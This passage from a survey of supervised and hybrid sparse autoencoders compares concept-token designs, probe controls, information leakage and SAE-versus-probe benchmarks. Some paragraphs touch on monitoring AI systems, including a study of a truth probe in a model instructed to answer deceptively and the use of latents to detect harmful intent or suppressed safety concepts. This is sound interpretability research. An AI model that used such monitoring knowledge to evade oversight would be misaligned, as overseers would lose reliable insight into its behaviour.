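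Their labelling loss rewards a latent for firing when its concept is present, but not for staying inactive when the concept is absent. It therefore trains recall directly and leaves precision mostly to the general sparsity penalty. A separate penalty discourages correlations between objects and styles, but not between two objects. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other.

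*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the SAE unchanged. For each concept, such as "smiling", it uses 1,000 images to train a linear map from the SAE's code to a change in the activation. It uses CLIP to check whether the changed image fits a description of the concept. It then assigns the concept the latents with the largest weights in the map.

This approach produced more selective edits than several image-editing methods. But the map adds its own direction to the activation instead of using the SAE's decoder. A successful edit therefore shows that those latents help predict a useful change, but not that their decoder directions would produce it.

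### Codes fixed in advance

The designs so far use an encoder to determine which latents are active. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) use labels instead, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. Their main version has no encoder and no sparsity penalty. Each concept has a block of ten entries in the code. The block holds the same ten learned numbers for every prompt that contains the concept, and zeros for all other prompts. Training adjusts these numbers and a linear decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding, the long vector that Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses to generate an image.

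This is simpler than it looks. The decoder turns the same ten numbers into the same vector every time, so the reconstruction is just a sum with one fixed vector per concept:

x̂ = u(blond hair) + u(blue eyes) + u(on a boat) + …

The method is therefore equivalent to a linear regression of the embedding on a list of the concepts present. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate concepts more finely. In this version, larger blocks could affect training but not what the model can represent, because one number per concept would already allow any vector u.

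They trained it on about 1,500 prompts that combined hair and eye colours, poses, objects and places. Some combinations never occurred in training, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. To produce an image of such a combination, they took the code of a prompt with brown hair, replaced the brown-hair block with the one for blond hair and gave the decoded embedding to Stable Diffusion. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair changed colour in all of them. They warn that this may be an easy task and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

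El Harzli and colleagues say that this structure guarantees interpretability. It guarantees that the "gun" block is active only for prompts with the "gun" label, but the block's vector could still include anything that usually accompanied guns in the training prompts.

Fixing the code in advance also gives up two of the main uses of an SAE. The model can't find concepts outside its list, as El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge, and without an encoder it can't determine which concepts a new prompt contains. They describe a version with an encoder but didn't train it, and that version still uses the labels to decide which blocks may be active. They don't report reconstruction error.

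#### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) had earlier used almost the same equation to build labelled dictionaries in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, but their purpose was to test how good ordinary SAEs were. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Previous research had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first.

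For each value of each attribute, they subtracted one average from another:

u(single name = Mary) = average activation when the single name is Mary − average activation over all prompts

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each attribute. To change Mary to Alice, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Alice's. They counted the edit as a success if GPT-2 then predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a prompt that contained Alice.

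This gave them a standard for judging SAEs trained on the same prompts. Ordinary ReLU SAEs rebuilt the activations well enough for GPT-2 to keep doing the task, but they were markedly worse for editing than the labelled dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to the dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit without regard to their labels. An SAE can therefore preserve a model's behaviour without being as useful for controlling it, even when trained only on the task. SAEs trained on general text were worse for both purposes.

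The dictionary also revealed features that the SAEs had missed. In one attention head, removing the single name affected GPT-2's answer about as much as removing the repeated name. The SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the single names, but never for more than 10% of the repeated ones. The labelled vectors for repeated names were slightly shorter than those for single names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for single names, the SAEs captured more of the repeated ones. This is expected, because weaker features contribute less to squared error.

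The method requires choosing the right attributes in advance, and Makelov and colleagues found that this choice was crucial. They could identify the attributes because other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 does the task, and because the sentences follow a template. For most behaviour of a large model, nobody knows the right attributes.

### Anchoring a concept while the network learns

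All of these methods add labels after the network is trained. Sparse Concept Anchoring (Fraser and Wielopolski) adds them during training, so that a concept ends up in a place chosen beforehand. "Sparse" here describes the labels, not the code. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or about 0.09%, had a label for the concept "red".

They tested the idea on very small autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a vector z with four or five entries and length one. Training combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on examples that point in nearly the same direction. For examples labelled "red", it adds

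1 − z·v

where v is the direction reserved for red. This term is zero when z points exactly along v. The unlabelled colours arrange themselves around it.

Deleting the reserved dimension removed red but also its opposite, cyan. Squared error rose from 0.00 to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, and did not change for the other colours tested. Cyan presumably used negative values of the same dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski prevented this by adding loss terms that push all examples away from the reserved dimension, while the labels counteract this push for red examples. Deleting the dimension then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan at 0.00. Replacing red with a random colour would give an expected error of 1/3, so the deletion essentially removed red.

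These figures come from the most selective of the leading candidates among 60 trained networks. Selectivity after deletion varied considerably among the others. The task is also unusually easy, since a colour needs only three numbers and the code had room for at least that many. Anchoring red took no capacity from anything else, so the nearly perfect reconstruction before deletion doesn't show how much anchoring would harm reconstruction in a language model. Fraser and Wielopolski propose testing a network the size of GPT-2, and expect that language may need a larger share of labels.

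Anchoring has one advantage over the other designs, which is that everything the decoder receives passes through the anchored code, so the network can't store a second copy of "red" outside the method's reach. Fraser and Wielopolski note that a transformer might still carry a second copy through its residual connections. Anchoring also requires training the network with the anchors in place, so it can't explain an existing model.

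### The designs compared

G-SAE and CB-SAE are the only hybrid designs here with published fidelity figures both with and without concept tokens. The two designs' figures use different measures on different kinds of model, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Design | Source of labels | When the labels enter | Room for discovery | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-SAE | Vision-language model and segmentation masks | Before the free tokens learn | 36 free tokens | No numerical comparison with a standard SAE |
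| AlignSAE | Known relation in each question | After an unsupervised phase | 100,000 free latents | Squared error, with no standard SAE for comparison |
| G-SAE | Labelled datasets | From the start, or by fine-tuning | More than 24,500 free latents | Loss recovered falls from 99.1% to about 97.7% for one concept and 89.7% for 24 |
| CB-SAE | CLIP's ratings of concept names | After pruning a trained SAE | 30,000 retained latents | ImageNet accuracy falls from 74.07% to 73.78% |
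| SAEmnesia | Text prompts | By fine-tuning a trained SAE | All latents without an assigned concept | Main results measure generated images, not activations |
| CASL | CLIP's comparison of images with descriptions | After the SAE is frozen | All latents | Labels leave the SAE unchanged |
| Decoder-only supervised SAE | Text prompts | Before training, as the code itself | None | None |
| Supervised dictionaries | Attributes of template sentences | When averaging the activations | None | Share of GPT-2's task performance kept, shown in graphs |
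| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Under 0.1% of examples per concept | While the network itself trains | The rest of a code with four or five entries | Error of 0.00 before deletion, on colours only |

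## Whether a supervised token reports the model or its labels

A concept token that detects beards accurately may show only that training with beard labels worked. The same objection has long applied to linear probes, and the encoder of a concept token is a probe or something very close to one. The argument has four steps:

1. Training with labels finds whatever pattern in the activations best predicts the labels.
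2. Activations can contain information that the network never uses to produce its output.
3. The labelling loss compares the token only with the labels, so it rewards used and unused information equally.
4. An accurate token therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the network relies on the concept or represents it as a single unit.

An ordinary latent may also be irrelevant to the output. But if an SAE trained without labels has a latent for beards, that is some evidence that beards are prominent in the activations. The existence of a beard token is not such evidence, because someone chose the concept in advance. The token can also learn the labeller's mistakes, a particular risk in Concept-SAE because its labels come from other AI models.

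### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe on these meaningless tags. A probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

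| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could learn almost any tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

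Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag, so the control never requires the probe to use context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that random tags were much harder to learn from a model with random weights than from a trained one. Accuracy on the control therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

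A better control targets the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. The probes could have done this partly by detecting a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

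The matching control for a beard token would shuffle the beard labels among the men and, separately, among the women. A token trained on the shuffled labels could learn that beards go with men, but nothing about beards themselves. It could still detect beards fairly well. In a dataset of 100 men, 40 of them bearded, and 100 women without beards, a token that gives every man the same high score and every woman the same low score detects beards with an AUC of 0.81. The real token's AUC is evidence about beards only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

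A second control would follow Hewitt and Liang more closely. The researcher would give each person a random label, use it for all that person's photographs, and test the token on photographs of the same people left out of training. A high score would show that the token can recognise individual faces and memorise their labels. Concept-SAE would also need a mask for this invented concept, such as the outline of the chin.

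Concept tokens also have a decoder, so the shuffled-label control should cover edits too. If setting the shuffled-label token to 1 corrects as many gender predictions as setting the real one to 1, the corrections are not evidence about beards in particular. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues can't replace this control, because they test whether parts of an SAE needed training, not whether the labels needed to be right.

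### Information that the network carries but does not use

A token could pass these controls and still describe something irrelevant to the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a linear probe could accurately decode the count from image patches containing objects, but those patches did not causally affect the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches did affect the answer, but the probe could decode the count from them only weakly. A count token trained on the last layer's object patches would therefore look better than one trained on the middle layers', even though the patches it described no longer affected the answer.

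Language models show something similar. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials where the model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, the probe identified the right answer on 73.9% of these trials, so the final layer contained information about the right answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to examine a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the SAE's latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 latents closest to the probe's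 direction were not among the 100 that would most affect the model's preference.

They then removed groups of latents and counted how often the answer flipped. In groups of 16, removing the shared latents flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random latents. The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from a larger group of 54 shared latents. When the researchers ranked the latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The shared latents should also do better anyway, because the researchers had selected them for their effect on the answer. The result still shows that a good match with a probe's direction is a poor way to find the latents a model depends on.

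### What a successful edit proves

Concept tokens arguably do more than predict labels. If changing a token changes the output in the way its label implies, the token must have some connection to how the network works. AlignSAE's swaps are good evidence of such a connection, because GPT-2 had to supply each person's facts itself.

However, a strong enough push can affect a network through a direction that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a later neuron fires when

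a + 0.1b − 1 > 0

and that on real inputs a is either 0 or 2, while b is either 0 or 1. Only a ever decides whether the neuron fires, because b adds at most 0.1. But if a researcher raises b to 20, the neuron fires even when a is 0. The edit succeeds every time, and a token aligned with b would look like a control for that neuron. Setting b to 0 on real inputs would reveal the mistake, because nothing would change.

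An edit is therefore more convincing if it stays within the range the token takes on real inputs, or if it replaces the token's value with one from another real input. Tiwari and colleagues made other useful checks. Removing their shared latents removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The answers also changed in a consistent direction. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. The edit changed some of the model's answers but did not make the model more honest.

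Language models often need much stronger pushes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried latent values between 100 and 575 and describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They still think steering can confirm a latent's label, because it tests cause and effect instead of correlation in one dataset. Steering can confirm a latent's effect, but not when the latent fires, as AlignSAE's slots trained without answer prediction showed.

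Yang and colleagues say that AlignSAE provides evidence that GPT-2 encodes information about the relations in a linearly accessible form. They caution that the one-to-one match between relations and slots comes from the training objective and need not reflect the model's own structure. Elsewhere they are less careful, saying that one can verify whether the model is using a relation by checking whether its slot activates.

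Their own study of GPT-2's training on two-step questions counts against that second claim. The slots became accurate early in training, well before GPT-2 could answer new questions correctly. Yang and colleagues call this a lag between "knowing" and "showing", and suggest that the model organised the relations internally before it learned to use them. If so, the right slot was active for a time while the model was not yet using the relation properly.

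### Leakage in both directions

Even if the network uses a concept, the concept's token may miss some of the information about it or include unrelated information. For example, some information about beards may leak into free tokens or the reconstruction error, and the beard token may also encode a person's gender.

Research on CBMs has mostly studied the second kind. Following information theory, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a concept representation *sufficient* if it retains all the information about the concept and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. Training a model to predict concept labels rewards sufficiency but does not penalize extra information. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict that the person is male.

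The extra information can concern the final answer or another concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines leakage between concepts i and j as

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

where I is mutual information, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of concept i, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the true labels. As with task leakage, only the excess over the true label counts.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage about the final answer by comparing two linear classifiers, one trained on the true concept labels and the other on the model's predicted concepts. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true labels do not. Estimating mutual information directly is harder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found on synthetic data that the estimates depended on the classifier,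 and that XGBoost, a decision-tree method, was the most reliable.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the concepts' excess information about the final answer was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information about it.

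#### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. If nobody labelled scales, a model restricted to its labelled concepts may not recognise reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the representation keeps the missing information and stores each labelled concept in a separate part that a person can edit.

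Its main example is a hybrid CBM for the CUB birds, with 22 labelled concepts and 500 free units. Hybrid CBMs usually respond badly to corrections, but this one was trained with an extra loss that penalised wrong final answers after every concept had been corrected. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a CBM designed to limit leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the hybrid's concepts by hand improved its answers.

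The paper also compares each model's five largest weights for each bird species. On average, the hybrid and the less leaky CBM shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two copies of that CBM with different random seeds. This suggests that the hybrid uses the labelled concepts in a similar way, although 500 free units with small weights could still have a large combined effect.

This solution doesn't transfer easily to concept tokens. The extra loss trains the part of the CBM that turns concepts into an answer, so that part learns to respond to corrections. An SAE is usually attached to a frozen network whose later layers never learned to respond to its tokens. In that case, the concept has to be stored in one place, and the token's direction also has to match something the later layers already use.

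#### Testing a concept token for leakage

A researcher can look for beard information outside the beard token with the test suggested for Concept-SAE, in which a classifier predicts beards from the free tokens alone, and then repeat the test on the reconstruction error. The classifier should be able to detect non-linear patterns because a decorrelation penalty can miss them. A score above chance isn't always a fault. For example, a free token for neckties will help predict beards because more men than women wear ties. The fair comparison is therefore with a classifier that predicts beards from the true labels of other properties, such as neckties and gender. A score well above that classifier's probably indicates a second copy of the concept.

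To test whether a token contains information beyond its concept, a researcher can compare examples that share the same true label. Among faces labeled clean-shaven, for example, the beard label is always 0, so it can't distinguish men from women. If the token's beard score still separates them, it contains information about something besides beards, unless some of the labels are wrong.

In a third test, the researcher sets the beard token to zero, keeps the free tokens, and checks whether the network still behaves as if it had seen a beard. This test is the most relevant for anyone who wants to edit the network, because a second copy of the beard information may be harmless if later layers ignore it. Measuring the token's accuracy can't replace this test, as AlignSAE showed when its swaps failed without the decorrelation penalty.

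### Known concepts without an SAE

If a researcher already has labels for a concept, a simpler method may work as well. Several studies in 2025 compared ordinary SAEs with such methods, and the results were mostly discouraging for SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They then added classifiers that used SAE latents to the candidates and checked whether the final choices improved. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly.

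Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no consistent advantage with training sets as small as two examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAEs had seemed more likely to help under these difficult conditions, since a classifier that starts from meaningful units might need fewer examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked harder for a strong baseline.

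Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detection and steering. They tested 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, as in the later study of 90 SAEs:

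| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent with labels greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, further evidence that a direction can predict a concept well without being useful for changing the output. The detection test may have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Poor automatic descriptions may also have hurt the SAEs' results, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

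ReFT-r1, the method AxBench introduces, is the closest alternative to a concept token. It learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it, so it is in effect a concept token without the rest of the SAE. The AxBench results also suggest that the linear probe that AlignSAE beat on two-step questions was a weak baseline, and ReFT-r1 would be a stronger one.

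A 2026 follow-up is more favourable to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents with the tags that people give their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that fired often on posts with that tag, and kept the best 50 pairs from each forum. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents was nearly as effective as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but less effective than prompting. Leaving out a filter that selected latents for their effect on the output made only a modest difference. So among these pairs, a latent that fired on the right posts usually had the right effect too.

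This shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, and that better labels help to find them. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so a user with a particular concept in mind may not find a good latent for it. A concept token is meant to help in that case.

### Discovery against use

Peng and colleagues see discovery as the main strength of SAEs and think these comparisons test them on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept and then acts on it, whereas in discovery the researcher is looking for the concept, for example when trying to learn what makes people click on a headline.

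One explanation for the negative results is that an SAE's code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. A classifier with enough data should therefore do at least as well using the activation directly. Steering by prompt works well because developers train language models to follow instructions. But neither a linear probe nor a prompt can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

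Two of their examples show how such a list can be useful. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as engagement with headlines, and turned the descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly. In another, researchers at Anthropic used a closely related method to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported that interpretation.

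Discovery also tolerates unreliable latents better than monitoring does. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for protests directly and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses half the protests may still have led to a true hypothesis, but missing half the cases would be a serious failure in a monitor for dangerous behaviour.

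The evidence for discovery is also limited. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs trained without labels could find known categories in the ADE20K scene dataset, by measuring how well the best latent for each category picked out the right image patches. The SAE's mean average precision was 0.224, compared with 0.093 for principal component analysis, the best of three older methods. But only 26% of categories had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3. SAE latents also picked out known traits that distinguish look-alike butterfly subspecies. These are rediscoveries, and the paper leaves the search for unknown traits to future work.

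Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, where they cite increasingly positive results, especially when cost matters. They also accept that someone who cares mainly about steering may reasonably give little weight to success at discovery.

The designers of hybrid SAEs would answer that users need not choose, because the free tokens remain available for discovery. Yang and colleagues see AlignSAE as most useful in fields with established lists of concepts, such as biomedicine, finance and law, where fixed slots mean users don't have to search through thousands of latents. They also suggest monitoring the slots for safety-related concepts to see whether something is suppressing them.

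But a user can have both by training an ordinary SAE for discovery and a separate probe or ReFT-r1 direction for each known concept. This leaves the SAE's reconstructions unchanged, whereas G-SAE's became less faithful after fine-tuning with labels. The user can also add concepts without retraining the SAE. To be worthwhile, a hybrid would have to steer better than the separate directions, or its free tokens would have to reveal more because the concept tokens already covered what was known. So far, the evidence for the second possibility is little more than the four free tokens that Ding and colleagues picked by hand.
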